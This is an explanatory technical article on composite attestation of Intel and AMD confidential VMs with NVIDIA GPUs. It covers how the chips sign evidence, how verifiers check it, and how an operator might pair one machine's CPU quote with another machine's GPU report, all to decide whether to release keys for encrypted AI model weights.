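# Composite attestation of CPUs and GPUs, and the chip makers who verify it

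## What is attestation, and why does a GPU need the CPU's as well?

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed proof of its hardware and the firmware and software it runs. Cloud customers use it before they send sensitive data to machines they don't own. AI workloads complicate the procedure because they run on at least two chips, a central processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU). The two often come from different makers, each with its own signing keys. Composite attestation checks the evidence from both chips together and produces one verdict.

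A company that has trained a language model might want to run it on a rented server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and uploads them. The cloud provider can copy the encrypted file but can't read the weights. However, the server needs the decryption key to answer queries, and once it has the key, anyone who can read the server's memory can read the weights. The company keeps the key on its own machine, called a key broker, and must decide whether to release it to the server.

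In the release notes of its attestation service, Intel (2025) lists an April 2024 demonstration of this pattern, in which the broker hands over the key to an encrypted AI model only after the service has attested the workload. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, describes a similar hypothetical case in its reference document on attestation, RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*). In that case, a manufacturer sends a machine learning model, or the key to one, only to devices that pass the check.

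### What the hardware protects, and from whom

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip or machine that the hardware isolates from the operator's own software, is meant to protect data during that computation. The Confidential Computing Consortium is the industry body for this technology, and its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, change the data, or change the code. The company in the example needs to prevent changes to the code as much as it needs to keep the data hidden, since altered code could write the decrypted weights to a disk.

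Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines under a hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among them and can normally read all their memory. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory and state the CPU protects from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary key. An engine in the memory controller encrypts the VM's private data when it is written to memory and decrypts it when it is read back. Intel's earlier technology, SGX, isolated single processes instead. Complex development and limited software compatibility hindered its adoption, according to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). Intel now plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Intel to phase out SGX after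 Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

Protecting a whole virtual machine (VM) lets customers run their programs unmodified, but it enlarges the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The Confidential Computing Consortium wants to remove the need to trust operating system and driver vendors, platform and peripheral makers, and service providers and their administrators. A confidential VM removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB, but customers must still trust the operating system inside the VM and, in a GPU workload, NVIDIA's driver.

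Software inside the VM can also restore the operator's access. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, which many clouds use to manage their workloads. An administrator with full Kubernetes privileges can run a standard command to open a session inside a confidential VM with root privileges, even though the CPU's isolation remains intact. Their remedy is to release keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and to disable memory dumps in the VM's kernel.

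The protection is meant to guard against the operator's software and staff: the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. It covers only some physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes basic ones, such as extracting data from chilled memory chips, monitoring a bus, and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. NVIDIA's scope is similar. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets the goal that devices spliced into the memory lines, or into the PCI Express (PCIe) lines that connect the CPU and GPU, should capture nothing useful. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

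The consortium also excludes two threats that matter to the company. The first is the operator switching the server off, which no TEE prevents. The second is an attack on the CPU during manufacturing, or while the factory creates or injects its keys. The customer depends on the chip maker's precautions at that stage.

### Who does what

RFC 9334 defines terms for the parties involved. Much of the evidence they exchange consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of firmware, software and configuration.

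| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence: signed data about its identity, firmware, software and settings | The rented server, with its confidential VM and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing keys, typically with certificates | Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that correct firmware and software should produce | The chip makers for their firmware, the company for its own software |
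| Verifier | Checks the evidence against certificates, reference values and a policy, and signs a verdict | An online service such as Intel's, or a program the company runs itself |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The key broker |

Because of this division of labour, the key broker needs only the public key of a verifier whose signature it accepts, and doesn't have to know about Intel's certificates or NVIDIA's firmware versions. It still applies its own policy to the verifier's verdict. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a business may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, a server can be genuine and correctly configured even though the company never meant to send its model there.

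The architecture also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the machine that attestation gathers evidence about, from trust, a choice the relying party makes. It lets one organisation fill several roles, and in the example Intel can be endorser, reference value provider and verifier for the same CPU. If Intel fills all three, the relying party does not get three independent opinions.

A server with a CPU and a GPU is what RFC 9334 calls a composite device, one whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of all its parts. The RFC's example is a large network router. Each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot, the lead attester, collects this evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the AI server, software inside the confidential VM collects evidence about the VM from the CPU and evidence about the GPU through NVIDIA's driver.

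### Nonces, and the two routes a verdict can take

A valid signature does not show when a chip made it. An operator could record good evidence in January, install altered firmware in February and present the January recording in March. Verifiers guard against this with a nonce, a fresh random number. The verifier sends the nonce, and the attester includes it in the data that it signs. If the signed data contains the same nonce, the verifier knows that the attester signed it after the nonce was created.

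Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may record measurements when it boots and sign them long afterwards, and that its state can change immediately after signing. So a nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old signed report, but it does not prove that the machine is still in the state described. Signed timestamps are an alternative, but they need a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs do not have their own. A third method distributes identifiers that many devices share for a limited period, so the verifier does not have to track a separate number for every request.

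The verdict can reach the key broker by either of two routes. In the passport model, the confidential VM sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and presents it to the broker, much as a traveller shows a government-issued passport. Intel designed its client software for this route. An application calls collectCompositeToken(), and the client gathers the evidence, sends it to the verifier and returns a signed token with separate CPU and GPU parts. The VM can keep the token and show it to other relying parties. Choosing a lenient verifier would not help the VM, because the broker decides which verifiers' signatures to accept.

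In the background-check model, the VM gives its evidence to the broker, which forwards it unread to a verifier and waits for a verdict, as an employer might check an applicant's references. The broker chooses the verifier directly and gets a fresh verdict, but it must contact the verifier for each appraisal and handle evidence that may contain sensitive details of the machine. In the passport model, the broker must instead make sure that a stored verdict is recent enough, using an expiry time or its own nonce.

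Neither route can produce a new verdict when the verifier is unreachable, and a composite verdict may depend on two services at once. Intel (2026) warns that if NVIDIA's online verifier is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. It advises customers to build in retries.

### Why the GPU's evidence is not enough

An H100 can sign evidence about itself, so the company might consider asking for that alone. Intel advises against this because a GPU by itself "is not a complete TEE for confidential computing". But Intel sells the CPU that would complete it, and the Confidential Computing Consortium expressly allows for trusted processing in a GPU. There is also good evidence that the H100 gives some protection to data already inside the chip. Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte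 register space, which holds its control and status settings. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of some four million reads returned zero, and only 1,042 returned other values. They could not establish what all of those exposed registers do, and asked NVIDIA to explain them. Confidential mode also blocks the host's direct access to the protected region of GPU memory.

The path the weights take to the GPU supports Intel's argument. They arrive encrypted in the confidential VM, where software receives the key and decrypts them. NVIDIA's driver, running in the same VM, then passes them to the GPU. The VM therefore holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU does. It also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues place it in the TCB and conclude that a compromised VM undermines the GPU's protection too. The decision to start work on the GPU is also made on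 the VM's side. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs may run on the GPU only after attestation has succeeded, and someone on the VM's side then switches the GPU to its ready state.

If the company checked only the GPU report, it would learn that a genuine H100 was running approved firmware in confidential mode, but nothing about the machine controlling that H100. If the operator had replaced the confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, the hypervisor could read the decryption key as soon as it arrived.

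CPU evidence alone does not show whether the GPU is in confidential mode, and outside that mode a host administrator can freely read GPU memory. But the CPU's evidence can cover the software in the VM, and that software can check the GPU locally and refuse to proceed if the check fails. RFC 9334 provides for this kind of internal verifier. The GPU's evidence cannot cover the CPU in the same way, because it describes only the GPU's own firmware and mode. A composite verdict also lets the company see both results itself before it releases anything.

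The CPU and GPU communicate over a PCIe connection, which the host can observe and tamper with. The CPU's hardware also blocks the GPU from accessing the VM's private memory, as NVIDIA explains, so the data must pass through memory that the host can read. When the driver starts, it opens a session with the GPU's firmware using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret even if others are listening, then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic; Gu and colleagues list 44 for an H100. To send a block of weights, the driver encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory outside the VM's protection. The GPU fetches the block, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. Each block carries an authentication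 tag, so decryption fails if anyone has altered it. Both sides also advance a counter with every message, which makes decryption fail if an old block is sent again.

Gu and colleagues found that on their H100, the contents of the driver's commands were encrypted but most of the accompanying metadata was in plain text, which lets a host follow the progress of the calls. The bounce buffers also slow every transfer by adding extra copying. Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation after the H100's Hopper, supports an alternative called TDISP, a protocol for attaching a device directly and securely to one confidential VM. The CPU must support TDISP too.

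### How the combined service came about

Intel (2022) announced an attestation service, code-named Project Amber, in May of that year. Until then, a customer might have had to rely on the cloud provider to vouch for its own servers. Intel presented the new service as a third party, separate from the infrastructure provider, that would bring "objectivity and independence". The first version was to cover only Intel TEEs, so Intel would be checking its own chips. Intel planned general availability for the first half of 2023 and reached it in September 2023, when the service became Intel Trust Authority.

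GPUs entered the plan shortly before that. NVIDIA had its own online verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), so a customer with both chips would have had to query two services and combine the results. In July 2023, insideHPC's *Intel, NVIDIA to Collaborate on Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported an agreement between the two rivals to spare customers this extra step. Customers could still call each service separately, or they could send a single request to Project Amber, which would contact NRAS for them.

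The combined check took another year to arrive. According to Intel's release notes, a test version appeared in June 2024, along with policies that could evaluate a TDX virtual machine and an H100 together. Both became generally available in September 2024. By June 2026, Intel listed support for the H100 and the Blackwell B200, with up to eight GPUs in one request.

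## What do the CPU and the GPU each sign?

Before the company's key broker releases the decryption key, it needs the verifier's assessment of two signed documents, a quote that describes the confidential VM and a report that describes the GPU. Intel certifies the keys used to authenticate the quote, and NVIDIA certifies those used to authenticate the report. The verifier must trace each document's signature to the chip maker's root certificate before relying on its contents.

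### How an Intel quote gets its signature

The quote begins in the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs on the CPU in a protected mode and manages the confidential VMs. The module measures each VM as it starts. When software inside the VM requests evidence, the module puts the measurements into a report, and the CPU adds a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key. That key never leaves the processor, so only the same processor can check the code. The company's broker runs on another machine, so it can't check the report directly.

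Intel's quoting enclave converts the report into a quote that a remote verifier can check. According to Schambach and colleagues, the VM sends its report to the enclave, which runs on the host but outside the VM, and the enclave returns a signed quote. The enclave first checks the authentication code, which shows that the report came from a TDX module on the same processor. It then signs the measurements with its attestation key. This form of TDX attestation still depends on SGX, which Intel plans to drop, because SGX isolates the enclave from the host's operating system. The host carries the messages between the VM and the enclave and can refuse to deliver them, but it can't alter them without invalidating the authentication code or the signature.

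The enclave generates the attestation key itself, so another key has to vouch for it. That is the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to one processor and to the security level of its firmware. A separate Intel enclave uses the PCK to sign a short statement that identifies the quoting enclave and contains a hash of the attestation key's public half. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK through an intermediate authority, which Intel's root certifies in turn. The verifier can get the certificates from Intel's online Provisioning Certification Service, and then works down the chain:

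1. It checks the PCK certificate against its own copy of Intel's root certificate and against Intel's lists of revoked certificates.
2. It uses the PCK to check the statement about the quoting enclave, and compares the enclave's identity with the values that Intel publishes.
3. It hashes the attestation public key that came with the quote and looks for the same hash in the statement.
4. It uses the attestation public key to check the signature over the VM's measurements.

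Every link in this chain belongs to Intel. The security firm CENSUS examined confidential VMs with H100s on early-access Google Cloud servers and found that the main attestation procedures worked as expected. It also listed limitations, including a signing process that concentrates trust in the vendors and firmware at the base of the system that outsiders cannot verify themselves.

### What a verifier reads in the quote

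A valid signature shows that the quote came from a confidential VM on a genuine Intel processor, unless someone has extracted the attestation key. It doesn't show whose VM it was, because the operator could start its own confidential VM, fill it with software that copies out model weights, and get an equally valid quote. The company therefore has to compare the quote's contents with values for software it has approved.

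MRTD is a SHA-384 hash of the VM's initial contents. As the host loads the first pages of memory, the TDX module adds them to a running hash, then freezes the result before the VM executes its first instruction. These pages usually hold only the virtual firmware, which then loads the operating system.

Four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover what the VM loads afterwards. Each starts at zero. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register, but can only extend it with the hash of the next component:

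new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the component)

The symbol ‖ joins the two values end to end. Each result depends on everything before it, so loading the same components in a different order gives a different value. A malicious kernel can only add measurements, so it can't remove its own. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the boot loader and kernel, and RTMR2 the kernel's command line and initial file system, while RTMR3 is free for applications. The VM also keeps a log of the components. Nothing protects the log itself, but a verifier can repeat the calculation from its entries. If the result matches the signed register, the log is complete and in order.

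On a typical TDX machine, a verifier that compared only MRTD would check the firmware but miss the kernel, initial file system and user programs. The program that will decrypt the company's weights normally appears in the RTMRs, or in a file system whose hash they cover. Descriptions of confidential computing often reduce these to one launch measurement. For example, *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running Kubernetes clusters on confidential VMs, describes a single measurement of firmware, kernel, initial file system and user programs, which the CPU computes before the operating system starts.

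The debug attribute records whether the VM's creator allowed debugging. If debugging is allowed, the host can read and change the VM's memory through the TDX module. The quote still has a valid signature, and the measurements can be identical to those of a protected VM, so a verifier that ignores the debug attribute could approve a VM whose memory is exposed to the host.

Intel raises a component's security version number when it fixes a vulnerability. The quote contains the number for the TDX module, and the PCK certificate contains numbers for the processor's microcode and related firmware. A CPU running old firmware can still sign a valid quote, so the verifier compares these numbers with Intel's published list of current and outdated versions.

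Report data is the only one of these fields that software in the VM can fill as it chooses. Its 64 bytes can hold a hash of the broker's nonce together with a public key that the VM has just generated. The broker can then encrypt the model's key to that public key, so that only the attested VM can decrypt it. Asad and colleagues use the same method for web connections, where the attestation report covers the public key in the server's certificate. The TDX module copies the 64 bytes without interpreting them, so they are only as reliable as the software that supplied them. A verifier should therefore check the measurements before relying on the report data. The same field can hold a hash of GPU evidence.

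### AMD's equivalent

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a confidential VM sends its request to the AMD Secure Processor, a separate controller inside the CPU, which signs the report directly without a quoting enclave. The signing key, called the VCEK, comes from a secret in the individual chip combined with its firmware versions, so a firmware update changes the key. An AMD intermediate key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate. Some clouds use a key that AMD derives for the cloud provider instead of the chip. The report contains 64 bytes of report data, firmware version numbers, a policy field that shows whether the host may debug the VM, and one launch measurement. It has no counterpart to the RTMRs. To cover the kernel, the VM's builder can include the kernel's hash in the initial contents or run a virtual security chip inside the VM that records later measurements. Gu and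 colleagues ran their H100 experiments on AMD servers of this type. The GPU's evidence has the same form whichever CPU it accompanies.

### The GPU's keys and its report

NVIDIA publishes no complete specification of how its GPUs produce evidence. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of the process by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software and comparing the results with its patents. They could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors generates the report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They concluded that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are in the part of the GPU that the customer has to trust anyway.

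During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. Each time it boots, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware stage by stage, then derives the attestation key by combining its fused secret with measurements of that firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Because different firmware leads to a different attestation key, this certificate is tied to the firmware present at boot. NVIDIA's verifiers compare the firmware fingerprint in the certificate with the one in the report and record the result as a separate check.

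The verifier starts the exchange with a 32-byte nonce. NVIDIA's driver passes it to the GPU in an SPDM request for signed measurements. The driver and the GPU also use the SPDM protocol to agree on session keys. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data that identifies the firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of one component or setting. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.

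Five certificates connect that signature to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The key derived at boot, which signs the report |
| Device identity | The GPU | The key in this GPU's fuses |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | The authority that issues device identity certificates |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver | The provisioner authority |
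| Root | The verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's root authority, which signs its own certificate |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because a compromised driver could supply an entire false chain, including the root.

### Revocation checks and reference values

A correctly signed certificate can still belong to a key that NVIDIA no longer wants anyone to accept. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates for verifiers to download. NVIDIA runs an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service, which answers queries about one certificate at a time with "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

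The operator could replay an old OCSP answer of "good" after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the guide to the results its verifiers return, lists two checks against this. The OCSP answer must carry a valid signature from a trusted responder and contain the nonce from the verifier's query. The guide also defines a warning for certificates on hold, a form of revocation that NVIDIA can later lift.

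Once the chain passes, the verifier has authentic measurements and needs the correct values to compare them with. NVIDIA publishes those values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). The verifier needs one for the vBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board, and one for the driver release. It reads both versions from the report and requests the matching files from NVIDIA's RIM service. An IETF wiki page on the service shows an identifier for each kind, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for a driver release on the H100's chip. Each manifest has its own certificate chain and signature, which the verifier checks the same way as the GPU's, with OCSP queries and its own copy of the root.

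The verifier then combines the values from both manifests into one list. At each index that a manifest covers, the GPU's hash must equal one of the allowed values. The two manifests must not both have an active value at the same index, and NVIDIA reports any such conflict separately. Gu and colleagues note that a single mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state. An early version of NVIDIA's remote verifier returned the indexes that failed, but the current list of claims has only an overall success or failure for the comparison.

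A match shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but not that the firmware is recent. The wiki page's April 2025 listing still included values for driver 535.104.05, released in 2023. A GPU running that driver could match that driver's manifest, unless NVIDIA had revoked the manifest's certificate. A company that wants current firmware must also set a minimum for the driver and vBIOS versions, which the verifier returns as separate claims.

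The name "driver manifest" is misleading too. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and found that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the driver loads firmware onto the GPU when it starts, and the GPU measures that firmware along with its own vBIOS and fuses, but NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". This agrees with the boot sequence that Gu and colleagues traced, in which the driver sends signed firmware images to the GPU and the GPU verifies them before running them.

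This is a large omission for the company, because an altered driver could leak the weights and session keys while the GPU's report showed no problem. Only the CPU's evidence can rule this out, because the RTMRs cover the kernel, and the kernel checks the file system against a measured hash.

### Who switches the GPU to ready

Passing attestation does not automatically put the GPU in its ready state, in which it accepts workloads, as NVIDIA warns in the documentation for its current attestation software. The user, or the control software that manages the machine, must run a command inside the VM with administrator rights:

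`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

Google Cloud tells its customers to repeat the command after every reboot. The command doesn't take the attestation result as input, so an administrator inside the VM could presumably run it without attesting the GPU. A ready GPU is therefore not evidence that anyone attested it. To make the check compulsory, the company can build the VM so that its startup program attests the GPU and runs the command only if attestation succeeds. It can then confirm from the CPU's measurements that the VM booted with that program.

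### Eight GPUs and their switches

Large models often need several GPUs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers connect them with NVLink, a fast direct link, and with NVSwitch chips that route the traffic. On Hopper, protecting that traffic would require an engine in one GPU to encrypt each transfer and an engine in another to decrypt it, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its multi-GPU verifier describes the alternative, protected PCIe mode (PPCIE). Traffic to the CPU stays encrypted, but data crosses NVLink unencrypted, and NVIDIA changes the security model to trust that link.

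The switches can then read whatever the GPUs exchange, so they join the trusted computing base and need their own evidence. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, each switch signs a report containing a nonce and measurements under its own certificate chain, and the verifier compares the measurements with a manifest for the switch's BIOS. All eight GPUs and four switches must belong to a single confidential VM, which keeps other customers off the shared links.

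NVIDIA's *Architecture* page gives the order of the checks. The tool counts the devices and confirms that each one has the right configuration. It attests the GPUs and, only if they pass, the switches. Next, it checks the topology, or whether the devices are connected to one another as expected. Finally, it sets the ready state itself, so the user of an eight-GPU Hopper server doesn't have to run the command. The acceptance policy comes with the tool, and users cannot configure it.

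In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and a different one for the four switches. The nonces therefore don't show that these GPUs connect to these switches, so the topology check has to establish that. NVIDIA's claims have optional fields for this check. A GPU's claims can include identifiers for its links to switches, and a switch's claims can include its own identifier and a list of its links to GPUs, so a verifier can compare the lists.

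Attesting the switches does not protect the data travelling over NVLink. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a reply confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but adds that equipment for decoding the proprietary protocol may be hard to obtain. That practical obstacle is weaker protection than encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur set protection against spliced-in devices as a goal for PCIe, but PPCIE mode does not extend that protection to NVLink.

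Blackwell removes most of this difficulty. Its NVLink hardware encrypts and decrypts at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, and a user in the same thread reports eight-GPU B200 systems working with 590-series drivers. Because the switches carry only encrypted data, they are outside the trusted computing base and the system uses the ordinary confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*. Google Cloud's programming interface reflects the change, with a PPCIE format for eight Hopper GPUs and four switches, and a newer multi-GPU format that has a list of GPU quotes. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the procedure for one GPU is the same on Blackwell as on Hopper.

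### What the evidence leaves out

The CPU's boot measurements describe software. They can show that the VM contains NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools, which suggests that its builder expected an NVIDIA GPU. But the hypervisor decides which device to attach, and the measurements don't show whether that device is genuine.

The GPU's report, in turn, does not identify the CPU or the confidential VM. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims, which covers both its local software and its online service NRAS, includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, its firmware versions, its debug status, the nonce and the results of the certificate checks, but no claim for the CPU, the VM or the VM's measurements. The nonce is the only value in the list that the requester chooses, so the report alone cannot show which VM requested it.

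One passage in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* seems to conflict with this, because it describes NRAS as checking the GPU's report combined with measurements from the CPU. However, the claims guide lists no result for a CPU measurement, and Intel says its own service sends GPU evidence to NRAS and copies the answer into a separate GPU section of its token. Even if NRAS received both documents, the GPU's signature would still not cover the VM's identity.

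NVIDIA's list also has no claim for whether confidential mode is on. Schambach et al. and Asad et al. both treat the report as confirmation of the mode, presumably because the measured settings include it.

The table assumes that every signature, revocation check and comparison has succeeded.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX quote | A confidential VM with these measurements and debug setting ran on a genuine Intel processor, with firmware at the stated security versions. Software in that VM supplied the report data. | Whether the attached GPU is genuine, and its firmware and mode. Software that nobody measured. |
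| AMD SEV-SNP report | A confidential VM with this launch measurement and policy ran on a genuine AMD processor with the stated firmware versions. Software in that VM supplied the report data. | The same facts about the GPU. Software loaded after launch, unless the builder arranged for its measurement. |
| NVIDIA GPU report | A genuine NVIDIA GPU with firmware that NVIDIA approved signed the report after the verifier created the nonce. | The confidential VM that uses the GPU. The kernel driver in that VM. Whether anyone checked the GPU before setting it to ready. |
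| NVSwitch report (Hopper, eight GPUs) | A genuine switch with an approved BIOS signed the report after the verifier created the nonce. | The confidential VM. The switch's links to particular GPUs, unless the optional identifiers are present. Any protection for data on the NVLink wires. |

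## What shows that both pieces of evidence come from the same machine?

The verifier needs a binding, something that shows the CPU quote and the GPU report come from the same machine and session. Valid signatures on both are not enough, because neither the quote nor the report identifies the other chip.

Suppose the company's verifier sends a nonce, N, to machine A, the rented server. Machine A has a genuine Intel CPU and runs a confidential VM, but the operator has left confidential mode off on its GPU. The operator also controls machine B, which has an H100 in confidential mode. The operator forwards N to machine B, whose GPU signs a report containing N, and sends the verifier machine A's quote with machine B's report. Machine B's report is a borrowed report, which means a genuine GPU report from one machine that someone presents as another machine's.

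Both certificate chains lead to the right roots, the measurements match the reference values and the nonce is fresh, so the key broker releases the decryption key to the VM on machine A. Unless software in that VM does its own check of the GPU, it loads the weights onto machine A's GPU, where a host administrator can read them. A combined verdict could list two passes without showing whether anyone checked that the chips are in the same machine. Researchers used a borrowed GPU report in the TEE.fail attack of 2025.

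Machine B does not have to be faulty, because its GPU responds to requests from the VM that controls it, and the operator can run that VM. Asad and colleagues note that confidential mode ties a GPU's protected state to a single confidential VM. This keeps a second VM from using machine B's GPU at the same time, but the VM that has the GPU can still pass the GPU's report to anyone.

### The same nonce in both documents

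The simplest way to bind the two pieces of evidence is to require N in both. The GPU report has a field for N, and N or a hash of it goes into the TDX quote's report data.

If the nonce N appears in both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence, both chips signed after the verifier created N. To conclude that the chips are in the same machine, the verifier also has to assume that whoever collected the evidence requested it from the right GPU. The operator can forward N to another machine, and the report from that machine's GPU will pass the check.

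A shared nonce makes borrowing less convenient, because the operator cannot reuse a recording and needs a working machine B every time the company asks for evidence. A strict time limit would add little protection. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX virtual machine and an H200 GPU, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds, even though the verifier ran on the same host. Forwarding a nonce to another server in the same data centre typically takes less than a millisecond, which is too little to detect against that variation.

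The company could derive the GPU's nonce from N and the VM's public key, but this would not show that the GPU and the VM are on the same machine. The GPU report would contain a value specific to that VM, but the public key is not secret, so the operator could compute the same value and send it to machine B, where the GPU signs any nonce it receives.

### A digest of the GPU report in the quote

The VM's software can also put a digest, or hash, of the GPU report into the quote's report data. An illustrative formula is:

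report data = H(N ‖ session key ‖ H(GPU report))

H is a hash function such as SHA-512, whose output fills the 64 bytes exactly. The session key in the formula is the public half of a key pair that the VM generates for its exchange with the broker. The order of the steps matters, because the GPU has to sign before the CPU does:

1. The VM receives N and generates the key pair.
2. Its software asks the GPU for a report containing N.
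3. It hashes the report, combines the result with N and the public key, and requests a quote with the final hash as report data.
4. It sends the quote, the public key and the full GPU report to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the report data in the quote.

If the values match, software in the VM chose this GPU report before the CPU's side produced the quote, so the host cannot swap the GPU report on its way to the verifier. If machine A's VM hashed a report from its own GPU and the operator substituted one from machine B's GPU, the calculation would give a different value. Including the public key ties the broker's encrypted reply to the same VM.

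The online guide *Binding* describes the same method for nonces and session keys, and grades how well systems use it. In the lowest grade, the report data is zero, fixed or unchecked, so anyone who obtains one valid quote can reuse it. The middle grade includes verifiers that accept old nonces or treat the comparison as optional. Only systems that use fresh data and reject every mismatch reach the top grade. The guide covers only the CPU's quote, but a GPU digest can fail in the same ways. For example, the digest gives no protection if the verifier never recalculates it.

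Even a strict comparison shows only what the VM's software hashed. The operator could start machine A's VM with a program that downloads machine B's report and puts its digest into the formula. The quote would be genuine and the verifier's calculation would succeed, so the verifier would accept machine B's report.

The difference would appear in the VM's measurements, which would include a program that the company never approved. If the verifier accepts only approved measurements, a VM that passes must be running the company's own collection program, which can request a report from the local driver and reject any that arrives over the network. The binding therefore depends on the CPU's evidence, even though it is meant to establish something about the GPU. It fails if someone steals the CPU's attestation key, because the thief can sign any measurements and report data.

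An administrator who can open a root session inside the VM, as in the Kubernetes case that Schambach and colleagues describe, could request a quote with report data of their own choosing, and the boot measurements would still describe the approved software. To rely on the digest, the company has to build the VM without that kind of access or restrict which programs can request quotes.

### A VM that checks its own GPU

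A startup program can also bind the two pieces of evidence by attesting the GPU with its own nonce and halting if the check fails. The company then checks only the CPU's quote and infers from the approved measurements that the GPU passed.

COCOON runs AI models inside TDX virtual machines. According to its *GPU Confidential Computing*, a service runs NVIDIA's attestation software while the VM starts up, before the program that sets up the workload. The service confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and checks its measurements, certificates and nonce. If any check fails, the VM does not finish booting. COCOON does not currently include the result in the certificate that a client sees when it connects, so the client has to rely on the VM's measurements.

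This defeats the operator's original method of sending machine B's report to the company's verifier, because that verifier does not use GPU reports. The software on machine A would detect that machine A's GPU is not in confidential mode and stop. The operator would instead have to get machine B's report to the VM through the connection that normally leads to machine A's GPU.

The company has to assume that the checking program is correct and that its policy is strict enough. If the policy is part of the measured image, the operator cannot weaken it unnoticed, but the company must approve new measurements whenever it changes the policy. A check at startup covers only the GPU present at that time. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that resetting a GPU destroys its temporary keys, so a replacement GPU would need a new encrypted session with the driver. The VM's software should repeat the check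 before it sends anything through that session.

The design by Schambach and colleagues combines local checking with an outside verifier. A module in the VM's kernel asks the driver to attest the GPU during startup, and the boot measurements cover that module. The VM then submits evidence about itself and the GPU to a separate service, which runs in its own TEE. If the evidence satisfies the customer's policy, the service issues the module a key for signing measurements of the AI application. The policy includes an identifier for the individual VM, so a second copy of the VM cannot use the same approval.

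A company could similarly have the VM check the GPU and put a digest of the GPU report into the VM's quote. An outside verifier could then examine the original report and apply a newer policy, but it would still depend on the VM's software to collect the report from the right device.

### Does the report belong to the encrypted session?

The operator has another way to attack because the host carries the messages between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU. On machine A, the host could present the VM with a simulated GPU, answer the driver's ordinary commands itself, and forward only the request for a report to machine B. The approved software would receive machine B's report from what appeared to be its own GPU, accept it, and put the correct digest into its quote. Both the digest and the local check would pass. COCOON is right that a host cannot forge NVIDIA's signature, but this attack only requires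 the host to forward a valid signature from machine B.

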